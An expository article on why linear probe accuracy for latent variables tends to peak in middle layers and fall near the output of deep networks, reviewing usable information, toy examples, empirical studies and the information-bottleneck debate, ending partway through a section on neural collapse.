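# Why probe accuracy for latent quantities can fall in the late layers of deep networks

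## What a layer-by-layer probe measures

A deep neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. For example, an image classifier given the pixels of a chair photograph computes dozens of successive representations before it outputs the label "chair".

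A latent quantity is a variable that helped to generate the input but that the network never receives as a label. In a photo of a chair, it might be the direction the chair faces or its distance from the camera. In a video clip, it might be the direction a ball rolls, and in a sound recording, a frequency. To find out where in a network such a quantity is available, researchers train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, on one layer's representations while the network stays frozen.

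Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of probe performance against depth. For many latent quantities, the curve climbs, peaks in the early or middle layers, and drops before the output, even though the network does its task well. The late-layer fall is the drop in probe performance from the best layer to the layers nearest the output.

### The probe and its score

Suppose a researcher has run n inputs through a network and knows the true value z of some latent quantity for each, perhaps because a simulator produced the inputs. Write h for the representation at the chosen layer. The probe's prediction is w·h + c, a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, and fitting the probe means choosing w and c to minimise

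Σ (z − w·h − c)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training inputs. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which helps to keep a probe with thousands of weights from fitting noise. With λ at zero this is ordinary linear regression, and with λ above zero it is ridge regression.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used ridge probes of this kind. They took the names of 39,585 places around the world, ran each through Meta's Llama-2 language models, recorded the representation at the last token of the name (a token is a word or a piece of one), and regressed latitude and longitude on it. They then scored the probes on places left out of the fitting. The usual score is

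R² = 1 − Σ (z − ẑ)² / Σ (z − z̄)²

with ẑ the probe's prediction and z̄ the mean. R² is the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and on held-out data a bad probe can go below 0. In the largest Llama-2 model, 60% of the way through the layers, the probe reached 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places in New York City. A quantity that a linear probe can predict on held-out data is linearly decodable at that layer.

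Whether an R² of 0.359 is low depends on how much the input reveals about the quantity being probed. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes reading R² between a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do from the whole input. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the studies' total precision, which depends on a hidden variation between studies. When the data changed, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative, not because the representation had got worse. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the range between floor and ceiling.

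A comparison between layers is safer in this respect. Every layer of one network receives the same inputs, so the floor and the ceiling are the same for each layer. If R² falls between layer 20 and layer 40, the cause is what the layers do to the representation or how the probe reads it.

### Why the label gets easier to read with depth

Early evidence suggested that probe accuracy generally rises with depth, which makes a late-layer fall surprising. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and trained them to predict the same label as the network. One of the networks they studied was ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A linear probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error was 94% after the first of the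 network's sixteen blocks of layers, 77% after the eighth, and 31% after the last. It rose only once along the way, by one percentage point.

Part of this follows from how such a network learns. Its final step is itself a linear classifier, which multiplies the last representation by a matrix of weights and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training reduces a loss, which is high when the probability of the right class is low. The loss can therefore become small only if a linear classifier can tell the classes apart at the last layer. Alain and Bengio wrote that the loss "applies a lot of pressure directly on the last layer". They regarded readability in the earlier layers as a by-product and could not fully explain why the improvement was so regular.

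The label is the only quantity that training requires to be readable from the last layer. Two versions of the network that assign the same probabilities to the classes have the same loss, whether or not a probe can read the direction the chair faces from that layer. Training may well make direction readable halfway through, if later layers need it to recognise chairs from odd angles, but by the last layer it may either keep direction readable or make it unreadable. In a language model, the next token takes the place of the label.

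Alain and Bengio concluded that neural networks are about "distilling computationally-useful *representations*". The publisher Manning's summary of a textbook chapter, *Interpreting what convnets learn*, similarly describes a network as an "information distillation pipeline" that discards irrelevant detail and amplifies information about the class. Distillation here means that task-relevant information becomes more concentrated as the signal passes through a single network. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word to mean training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

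### The late-layer fall

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two kinds of network that learn by filling in hidden parts of a video. They rendered 392 short clips of a single rolling ball, covering eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and applied a linear probe to every layer. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through. At about the same depth in V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy at distinguishing physically possible clips from impossible ones jumped from near chance (50%) to between 85% and 95%. Direction and physical possibility were both most readable in the middle of the network and became less readable toward the output.

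Joseph and colleagues also ran a test without a linear probe. They trained a new predictor network from scratch on top of each layer of one V-JEPA 2 encoder and measured how well each network's prediction error distinguished clips of impossible events from clips of possible ones. The middle third of the encoder again gave the best results.

Probe scores also fall by the final layer in other kinds of network. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports results for a probe that detects unanswerable questions in the language model Qwen-7B. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and 0.845 at the final layer. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a probe on a robot-control model that estimates how far the robot has got with its task. Its R² was below zero in the first five layers, stayed at roughly 0.33 to 0.39 through the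 middle and deep layers, and collapsed at the last layer.

The fall is common but not universal, so an explanation of it has to allow for networks that hardly show it. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), the same unanswerable-question probe stayed close to its peak at the final layer of two other models of similar size, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for place and time climbed through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Some falls are also much smaller than the one in Qwen-7B. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a probe for physical plausibility peaked at 70.1% at layer 5, dipped to 62.1% at layer 7 and recovered to 66.0% at layer 11, with margins of one to three points on each figure.

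The late-layer decline is puzzling partly because it conflicts with the picture of depth as steady refinement, which the label curves seemed to confirm. A sharper puzzle comes from comparing theory with experiment. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the idea that networks encode features of their input as directions in the space of representations. The theoretical results it covers concern the final layer, where the softmax and cross-entropy loss that make the label readable also promote linear structure for certain concepts. Yet experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure earlier. In a model that plays Othello, probes for whose piece occupies a square worked best at the fourth of seven layers, with 99% accuracy. In a 28-layer language model, probes for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness did best at the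 fifteenth. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch among the field's open problems, writing that it "remains unclear" why linear representations are stronger in intermediate layers than at the end.

### Present, readable, used

If we conclude from a drop in probe score that a network has lost information about a latent quantity, we conflate three separate claims about that quantity. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, quotes early papers that took a low score as a sign that the property was absent from the representation.

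The weakest claim about a latent quantity is that the information is present, meaning that some decoder, however complicated, could recover the quantity from the representation. A stronger claim is that a linear probe can read it. The claim that the network uses the quantity is different in kind because it is about what the later layers do. The probe isn't part of the network, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the quantity. The network can use a quantity that no linear probe can read, and a quantity may have no effect on the output even if a probe can read it.

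Gurnee and Tegmark give an example of how a probe might mislead. Suppose a language model stores only which country a place is in, as a set of yes-or-no features. A latitude probe could give each country feature a weight equal to the latitude of that country's centre and score well, although the model does not represent latitude. To check for this, they refitted the probes with whole countries left out. Their error measure, on which random guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest model. The probes tended to place the missing countries correctly relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned something like real coordinates, but it does not show that the model uses them.

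To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers have to intervene on the representation, changing it along the direction that encodes the quantity and checking whether the output changes to match. Lee and colleagues define separate conditions for whether a linear representation forms and whether the network uses it.

### Two measures of information

The gap between "present" and "readable" has an exact form. Shannon's mutual information, I(z; h), is the average amount by which knowing the representation h reduces uncertainty about z, for an observer with unlimited computing power. It measures presence. A theorem called the data processing inequality governs how it changes with depth. If the second layer computes its representation h₂ from h₁ alone, then

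I(z; h₂) ≤ I(z; h₁)

An observer who has h₁ can run the second layer to get h₂, so they can work out from h₁ anything they could work out from h₂. Shannon information about a latent quantity can therefore stay level or fall with depth, but it can't rise.

The inequality holds for a layer's whole representation, but probes often use only a part or a summary of it. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at one token can gain information that was previously at another. An average over a video's patches, which Joseph and colleagues used for most of their linear probes, can also gain information from one layer to the next. In these cases, probe accuracy can rise with depth without contradicting the inequality.

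Readability calls for a different measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define one by restricting the observer to a fixed family V of decoders. Each decoder f turns a representation into a probability distribution over z. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise any decoder in the family can achieve:

H_V(z | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[h](z)]

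Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over the best decoder that sees nothing:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z | ∅) − H_V(z | h)

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, the surprise is squared error plus a constant, and usable information equals R² times the variance of z. Given enough data, the R² of an unpenalised linear probe therefore measures usable information on a scale from 0 to 1.

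The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. An observer limited to linear decoders cannot apply the second layer to h₁ before decoding, because that layer is nonlinear and the combination would not be a linear decoder. Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. Given unlimited computing power, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about any topic, but for a realistic reader, decryption raises the usable information from about zero to a great deal. Conversely, a layer that scrambles a quantity lowers the usable information about it without destroying any Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* makes the same point about linear probes, noting that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of total information but very little that a linear predictor can use.

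So Alain and Bengio's rising curve is compatible with the theorem. The photograph's pixels hold at least as much Shannon information about its class as the last layer does, but the layers convert that information into a form a linear classifier can use.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, measured linearly usable information layer by layer. They gave chat versions of Llama-2 either true or false passages about 50 well-known facts, followed by a question, and trained linear probes at the question's last token to tell which kind of passage the model had read. Usable information generally rose with depth in all three model sizes, but only in the largest, with 70 billion parameters, did it drop over the last few layers. Their guesses about the reason include that the large model's last layers remove shortcuts. The measurement alone doesn't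 show whether the information was gone or just harder for a linear probe to read.

### One falling curve, three causes

A toy network shows how much a falling curve leaves open. Let a and b be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose the task needs only a. The first layer's representation is (a, b), from which a linear probe reads b perfectly. Here are three things the next layer might hold:

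| Next layer | Shannon information about b | R² for b, unpenalised linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 bits | 0 |
| (a, ab) | 1 bit | 0 |
| (a, 0.01b) | 1 bit | 1 |

All three serve the task equally well, since a is there to read in each.

In the first case b is gone, and no decoder of any kind will bring it back.

In the second case the two numbers still determine b, because their product is a·ab = b (a² is always 1). A network can compute ab with little difficulty, since it equals |a + b| − 1 for these values and an absolute value takes only two standard units. But linear regression can't recover b from a and ab. If the two numbers are plotted against each other, the four cases form a square, with b = +1 at two opposite corners and b = −1 at the other two. Averaged over the corners, b is uncorrelated with both a and ab, so the best linear prediction is always zero. If a third layer then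 multiplied the two numbers, the probe's R² for b would go from 1 to 0 and back to 1, while the Shannon information about b stayed at one bit.

In the third case, b is linearly present but tiny. A weight of 100 on the second number recovers it exactly, but a ridge probe that strongly penalizes large weights will score much lower.

With this ridge probe, all three networks produce a curve that starts high and drops, so telling them apart takes a second measurement. Rescaling the numbers before fitting identifies the third network, and using a probe that can multiply identifies the second.

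Real networks encode some information nonlinearly. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compares several probes on the V-JEPA family, each at its best layer, using pairs of videos that test intuitive physics. Linear probes scored about 43% to 48%, small neural networks scored 72% to 88%, and probes that could also attend to the order of events scored above 93%. However, a flexible probe may learn the task itself rather than read out information the network already contains. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels that the probes could only memorise. Nonlinear probes tended to do well on those labels too, so some of their advantage on real labels may come from the probe. Some of any probe's score may also come from features that a network with random weights would supply.

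## First view: the network extracts a quantity, uses it and then removes it

Some quantities are intermediate results that a network needs to compute its answer but not afterwards. On the first view, probe accuracy falls in the late layers because early layers extract such a quantity, middle layers compute with it, and later layers remove it. If so, probe accuracy should peak at about the depth where the network uses the quantity.

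### Continuing an oscillation

Suppose a network sees evenly spaced samples of a sine wave and has to predict the next one. If ω is the angle the wave advances between samples, then

next = 2cos(ω) · current − previous

whatever the wave's height and starting point. The input doesn't contain ω as such, but three samples determine it. Applying the rule one step earlier and rearranging gives

2cos(ω) = (current + earliest) / previous

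where "earliest" is the sample before the previous one.

If a wave's last three samples are −0.5, 0.5 and 1, then 2cos(ω) = (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, and the next value is 1·1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a second wave's samples are −1.75, 0.5 and 2, then 2cos(ω) = (2 − 1.75)/0.5 = 0.5, and the next value is 0.5·2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The correct output is the same for both waves, although the first advances 60 degrees per sample and the second about 75.5. If the last layer held only the prediction, both waves would have the same representation there, and no probe could tell their frequencies apart.

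The example shows that a network can discard ω without performing worse, but not that it will. As with the direction a chair faces, the loss doesn't penalise keeping ω, so something else has to favour removal. In a plain feedforward network, each layer sees only the previous layer's output. ω is easily lost there because every later layer would have to copy it forward, and training doesn't reward this. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a quantity stays in the sum until later layers cancel it or obscure it with larger numbers.

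The network also doesn't have to hold ω as a separate number at any point. It could multiply the current sample by (current + earliest) and then divide by the previous sample, which gives the same prediction without computing 2cos(ω).

### Contrast and edges in an image classifier

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*. They studied VGG-16, a plain feedforward image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds to one patch of the image, called its receptive field, and the patches grow with depth. Muratore and colleagues picked 250 units at random from each layer, showed the network 1,500 ImageNet photographs, and computed four properties of the patch in front of each unit:

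- luminosity, the average brightness
- contrast, the amount by which brightness varies across the patch
- orientation, the angle of the dominant edge
- corners, the angles of the two most prominent edges

Many patches have no clear edge, so the orientation analysis used only the 200 units per layer and the 500 images per unit with the strongest edges. It also excluded the first two layers, whose patches are too small to have a meaningful orientation.

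They then calculated the Shannon information between each unit's activation Y and the property X, with both sorted into 20 bins, and divided it by the entropy of the property. A layer's score is the average over its units:

U = average of I(X; Y) / H(X)

The score would be 1 if any single unit were enough to identify the property's bin, and 0 if single units carried no information about it.

Contrast information peaked in the third convolutional layer, and orientation information peaked in the fifth layer. Both then dropped sharply and ended up lower than in the same architecture with random weights. Information about the object's category, however, stayed low for about half the network's depth, rose through the last convolutional layers, and jumped in the fully connected ones.

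Muratore and colleagues interpret these curves as evidence that the network builds each feature from the previous one, using contrast to find edges, edges to find corners, and corners to find shapes. Once a layer has built the next feature, they argue, sensitivity to the previous one "might become useless or even harmful" in later layers. Contrast and orientation peaked in the order this account predicts. Corners fit less well, since they peaked in the fifth layer alongside orientation rather than after it, although they then declined more gradually. Luminosity shows no extraction, as it fell from the first layer onwards. Most of the loss happened in that first layer, where the trained filters have positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, so a uniformly brighter patch hardly changes their output.

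To test whether the later layers actively remove information, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks that kept the trained weights up to a chosen layer and had random weights after it. In the hybrids, contrast information kept growing through the random convolutional layers and fell only at the second fully connected layer, so the steep decline in the fully trained network comes from what its later layers learned. The evidence for orientation was mixed, because orientation information still dropped a good deal with random weights after layer 5, though less than in the fully trained network.

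### The parallel with rat visual cortex

The same group compared VGG-16 with recordings from V1, LM, LI and LL, four successive areas of the rat's visual cortex that process objects. The recordings covered 771 neurons in anaesthetised rats that were shown ten objects in 38 views each. Earlier analyses had found that single neurons carry less and less information about luminosity and contrast from V1 to LL, and more about which object is in view. In the later areas, fewer neurons respond to a single orientation and more respond to pairs of orientations, as a corner detector would.

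The rat data show the decline but not the rise before it. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to the recordings starting in V1, which comes after the retina and the thalamus, where contrast detectors first appear. They match the four areas only roughly to layers 5 to 8 of VGG-16.

They also compared intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. A curled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even though it sits in three-dimensional space. Ansuini and colleagues had found in 2019 that the intrinsic dimension of image representations rises through the early layers of many classifiers and then falls steeply. They conjectured that properties such as luminosity and contrast dominate the early representations, and that the dimension rises as the network removes them and other differences between images become more prominent. The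 later fall would come from compression towards the object classes.

In the rat, the dimension was lowest in V1, highest in LI, and lower again in LL. The final drop was much smaller than in artificial networks, but LL isn't the last stage of the pathway. The dimension therefore rises along a pathway known to lose luminosity and contrast information, as the conjecture requires. This is only a match between two trends, because Muratore and colleagues did not vary the amount of luminosity information to test whether the dimension changed with it.

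### Single units and whole layers

None of these VGG-16 curves shows probe accuracy, because the score U averages over units taken one at a time, whereas a linear probe combines all the units in a layer. Suppose b is +1 or −1, and c is an unrelated whole number that ranges over thousands. If one unit's activation is c + b and another's is c − b, either unit alone carries almost no information about b, but half their difference is exactly b. A layer that mixed b with c in this way would score close to zero on U and 1 on a probe's R².

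Muratore and colleagues point out that U can rise as well as fall with depth, because the data processing inequality applies only to whole layers. They did train linear classifiers on groups of units, but to decode the object's category, not contrast or orientation.

A second complication is that receptive fields grow with depth, so the area over which a unit's contrast is measured increases from a few pixels in early layers to most of the photograph in late ones. Because the quantity changes from layer to layer, this comparison is less reliable than an ordinary layer-by-layer probe. *Prune and distill* is good evidence that individual units stop tracking contrast and edges, but the layer as a whole may still encode them.

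### Distractors in a model of speeded decisions

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024), a psychology study, measured both things in the same network. It modelled people playing an online game in which a group of arrow-shaped birds appears on the screen and the player reports which way the central bird is pointing. People are slower and make more mistakes when the other birds, called flankers, point a different way. The birds' layout and position on the screen also vary, without affecting the right answer.

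The model passes the image through a seven-layer convolutional network, which outputs one number for each of the four possible directions. Each number sets how fast evidence for that direction builds up, and the model chooses the first direction whose evidence reaches a threshold. Jaffe and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 75 players, using the images, choices and response times from 25,000 trials per player. They then trained linear classifiers on every layer to read the central bird's direction and the irrelevant features.

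The classifiers' accuracy for the central bird rose from 27% in the first layer, close to chance (25%), to at least 97% in the fourth. Accuracy for the flankers' direction and the layout started low, rose in the middle layers and then declined. Accuracy for the birds' position on the screen rose until the second-to-last layer and dipped slightly in the last. These classifiers are population probes, so the rise and fall here is in what a linear probe can read.

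Jaffe and colleagues also trained 75 networks of the same design simply to give the right answer, rather than to imitate people, whom the flankers distract. Information about the flankers rose in those networks too, so imitation alone does not seem to explain why a network extracts the direction of birds it should ignore. They suggest that the network first works out direction in general, for every bird at once, and then separates the central bird from the rest. In the middle layers, the activity patterns that encode the central bird's direction lie close to those that encode the flankers', which fits a shared first step. The flankers' direction would then be a by-product of a stage the task needs, much as the first view proposes.

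The evidence gives less support to the claim that the network removes the quantity after using it. The flankers' direction stayed fairly easy to decode in the late layers. Single-unit information fell much further than decoding accuracy, even for the central bird, whose direction the network needs to the end. Between the fourth layer and the last convolutional layer, single-unit information about the central bird's direction dropped, but classifiers could still decode it almost perfectly. The VGG-16 curves leave open the possibility of such a gap between single-unit information and decoding accuracy, and this trained network shows one.

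Jaffe and colleagues found almost no sign that models that keep more flanker information make more flanker errors, as they should if deleting the flankers is what protects the answer. Fewer errors went with a larger angle between the patterns for the flankers and those for the central bird. In later layers the two sets of patterns move towards a right angle, so a layer that reads along the central bird's directions picks up little from the flankers. The networks trained on the right answers separated the two sets further than the models of people did, and their accuracy did not drop when the flankers disagreed with the central bird. Yet a classifier could read the flankers' direction from their last two convolutional layers about as well as from those of the models of people. A network can therefore make irrelevant information harmless without removing it.

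### Parameters inferred from context

The oscillation example has close relatives in research on in-context learning, where a transformer has to infer a rule from examples in its prompt. One of them shows the full rise and fall with linear probes. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023), each prompt consists of 41 pairs (x, y) that follow

y = w·Φ(x) + noise

The function Φ is a small random neural network that stays fixed throughout training. The weights w change with every prompt, and a 12-layer transformer has to predict each y from the x before it and the earlier pairs. A sensible method is to compute Φ(x), estimate w from the earlier pairs by ridge regression, and multiply the two. In the basic setting Φ(x) has 20 coordinates and the prediction is a single number, so Φ(x), like the frequency of the wave, is needed to compute the answer but isn't determined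 by it.

The probe error for Φ(x) fell through the lower layers and then rose through the upper ones, while the error for the ridge prediction fell throughout. When Φ was a deeper network, Φ(x) took more layers to appear. The stages were especially distinct in one transformer, where Φ(x) was clearest at layer 5, a copy appeared on the y tokens at layer 6, and the regression began at layer 7.

*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* also tests whether the upper layers do the regression. The experiment discards the first four layers of a trained transformer and feeds plain linear regression problems to the remaining layers through a newly trained one-layer adapter. The upper layers solved these problems almost optimally, while a one-layer transformer on its own did no better than a trivial guess. The upper layers can therefore do regression on features computed elsewhere,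 as this view proposes. This is only indirect evidence that they use Φ(x) on the original prompts, because the experiment doesn't alter Φ(x) there. A rising linear-probe error also doesn't show whether the network has removed Φ(x) or only changed its form.

Other studies of this kind find intermediate results but don't report that they disappear. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) examines a 16-layer transformer that does linear regression from its prompt. The sum of each input times its output, an early step in the standard calculation, became readable at around layer 7, and the estimated weights at around layer 12. This order fits a network that works in steps, and like ω, the weights are no longer needed at the end. But the study doesn't describe a later fall in probe accuracy for either quantity, and a small neural network read both better than a linear probe.

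Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on the oscillation problem itself, giving them the position and velocity of a mass on a spring at each step. They define an intermediate as a quantity that the network uses to compute the output but that is neither input nor output. They used probes to compare three numerical methods the networks might have learned. The best match was the exact method, which multiplies the current position and velocity by a 2×2 matrix that depends on the frequency and the time step. When they overwrote a layer's activations with values rebuilt from this matrix, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guesswork, so the networks probably do use it.

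Probing these networks for the frequency alone might therefore miss what they encode best, which is the table. Kantamneni and colleagues score each network by its best layer, which is enough to show that the intermediate exists but not what happens to it in later layers. *Decoding In-Context Learning* (2023) leaves the same question open for large language models. It finds that a line's slope becomes easier to decode from Vicuna and Llama-2 as the prompt includes more points, at every depth tested except the first layer, and it describes no late decline.

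*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) reports that across 12 pretrained language models, the representation of which task the prompt calls for is concentrated in a band of middle layers. It also proves that once a layer holds the right mixture of candidate tasks, two more transformer blocks can be enough to turn it into a near-optimal prediction. The task's identity would then be of little use in the remaining layers, but its concentration in the middle layers doesn't prove that later layers remove it.

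The small transformers that Yan and colleagues trained allow a sharper test of this view. One kind receives rolls of a biased die and has to infer the die's six probabilities. These are also the ideal prediction for the next roll, so the last layer must keep them. Another kind, with the same architecture, receives a sequence that moves between six states and has to infer a 6×6 table of transition probabilities. To predict the next state, it needs only the row for the current state. If the first view is right, then on tables the network hasn't memorised, the other five rows should fade in the late layers, while the die's probabilities should remain.

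### Hidden grammar variables

Artificial grammars offer another check, because the experimenter knows every hidden variable. In these grammars a top symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of those expands in turn, and the bottom row is the sentence. The network receives only the sentence, so it has to recover the symbols higher up to predict a missing word well.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers with 6 and 12 layers to predict the last word of such sentences. Linear probes could read the most abstract hidden symbol by the middle layer, and the second half of the network used it to refine the prediction. These results match the first view on extraction and use but not on removal, because accuracy for the hidden symbol levelled off at the middle layer and did not fall in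 the later layers.

This is more telling because of where Parley probed. The symbol governs the first nine words, and the probe reads it at the ninth, but the network makes its only prediction at the 26th. Nothing reads the last layer's representation of the ninth word, yet the hidden symbol was still readable there. Evidently, a transformer doesn't clear a quantity out of its running sum just because the quantity is useless.

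In the regression experiment with Φ(x), by contrast, the upper layers were still using the tokens where the probe error rose. The x tokens had to carry a prediction, and the y tokens had to supply the regression. Perhaps a transformer loses a quantity only where other information has to replace it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this is true.

A third study fits that idea. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer transformer to predict the next word at every position in sentences from a grammar where every symbol expands into exactly two. At the second word, the embedding encodes the word itself, while the first layer encodes the hidden symbol that produced the first two words. At the fourth word, the second layer encodes the symbol one level higher, which produced all four. This higher symbol contains everything about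 those words that matters for the rest of the sentence, so the network can discard the words, just as it could discard ω once it had the next sample. The pattern was clear in the first two layers but less so in the next two, where some symbols stayed encoded beyond the stretch of text they govern.

However, Cagnetta and Acevedo measured this by predicting the activations from the hidden symbols, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. This regression shows how much of a layer's variation each symbol accounts for. A word that accounts for very little of the variation may still be perfectly readable, like the second number in the toy representation (a, 0.01b).

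## Second view: late layers compress whatever does not separate the outputs

The evidence for the first view supports extraction better than removal. The second view explains removal without assuming that the network used the quantity first. It holds that training on a narrow target pushes late layers towards representations that differ only where the outputs differ. A chair classifier would lose the direction a chair faces because direction doesn't separate chairs from tables, whether or not its middle layers had used direction to recognise the chair.

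If the network removes each quantity after using it, probe accuracy should fall at a different depth for each quantity, soon after the network uses it. If late layers compress in general, probe accuracy should start to fall at about the same depth for all quantities that don't separate the outputs, including those the network never needed. Under this second view, the fall should also be steeper when the target has fewer distinct values.

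### The information bottleneck

In 1999 Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed a definition of the ideal summary of an input. If X is the input, Y the label and T the representation, the ideal T minimises

I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

The first term penalizes each bit the representation carries about the input, and the second rewards each bit it carries about the label, with β setting the size of the reward. A bit unrelated to the label adds to the penalty without adding to the reward, so the ideal representation leaves it out.

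In the toy network with inputs a and b, where the task depends only on a, the representation (a, b) scores 2 − β, while (a) scores 1 − β, which is lower, and therefore better, for any β. But (a, ab) and (a, 0.01b) also score 2 − β because b can be recovered from either one, so scrambling or shrinking b isn't compression by this measure.

Ordinary training minimises only the prediction error, which includes no penalty for keeping information about the input. Applying the bottleneck to deep networks therefore requires the further claim that training compresses anyway. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made that claim in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, after training small networks to sort 4,096 input patterns into two groups. They estimated mutual information by dividing each unit's activation range, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins.

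Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the layers gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights from a small random batch of examples at a time. Once the error is small, they argued, the weights mostly drift at random, and the drift erases details of the input that aren't needed to predict the label.

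### The dispute over compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019) and found that the result depended on the type of unit. The original units applied the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. They replaced these with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Information about the input then rose throughout training, with no compression phase.

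They traced the difference to the binning. If a network has continuous activations and no randomness, the mutual information between a layer and the input is generally infinite, so any finite estimate depends on the bins or on noise assumed for the calculation. As the weights of a tanh network grow, its activations move toward −1 and 1, until almost all of them fall into two of the 30 bins. The estimate for a unit then drops to about one bit, although its exact activation may still distinguish every input.

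Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the rest of the claim. They saw similar compression when they computed each update from the whole training set, which removes the randomness. Some of their networks compressed and still overfitted, and others generalised well without compressing.

However, one of their experiments supports the second view. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the answer and 70 were noise. Total information about the input was not compressed, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. This fall happened while the network was fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

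Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, found compression with ReLU units too, in a task where most of the input was irrelevant. They generated 500-number inputs from a hidden code of 100 numbers and trained networks to report the sign of the first number in the code. They restricted how the weights could change so that they could calculate the mutual information with a method from statistical physics. Information about the input fell in every hidden layer during training, apart from a brief early rise in some. But to explain the late-layer fall in probe accuracy, compression would have to be stronger in deeper layers, and it was not. Gabrié and colleagues also wrote that the link between compression and generalisation "remains elusive".

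Schneider and Prabhushankar did find an effect of depth using a different measurement. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, they trained decoders to reconstruct the input image from a single layer's representation at many points during the network's training. The reconstruction error stayed level at first, then fell, then rose late in training. The rise was clearest in layers near the output and not noticeable in layers near the input.

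Their analysis of a one-layer classifier suggests how this happens. Suppose each class contains some examples with strong features and some with weak ones. Early in training, the network gives the correct class a high probability for strong examples and a lower one for weak examples, so feature strength, a latent quantity, can be read from the output. As the classifier improves, the probability approaches 1 for both, and feature strength can no longer be read from the output.

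Whether training has a separate compression phase remains unsettled. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence inconclusive. It examines networks with discrete activations, for which mutual information is finite without added assumptions, and concludes that compression doesn't necessarily indicate better generalisation. But *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that a language model with 7 billion parameters did go through a separate compression phase, which was slow and took up most of its pre-training.

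*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) points out that in networks without randomness, binned estimates can track how tightly the representations cluster rather than a loss of information. If this is true of the disputed estimates, the tanh networks did compress in a geometric sense, which matters here because a linear probe's accuracy depends on the geometry of the representations.

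### Neural collapse and its rate

The extreme form of this clustering is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. If training continues long after a classifier labels its training examples correctly, the last-layer representations of examples from the same class become nearly identical, while those of different classes move as far apart as possible. A collapsed classifier with ten classes maps every training example close to one of ten points.

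Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, measure how far each layer has gone in this direction with the ratio

C = within-class spread / between-class spread

Within-class spread is the average squared distance of representations from their class average, and between-class spread is the average squared distance of the class averages from the overall average. Wang and colleagues proved that in a deep linear network, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, C shrinks at a geometric rate. Each layer multiplies it by roughly

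ε² / n^(1/L)

where n is the number of training examples per class, L is the number of layers, and ε is the factor by which a layer scales most directions that don't separate the classes.

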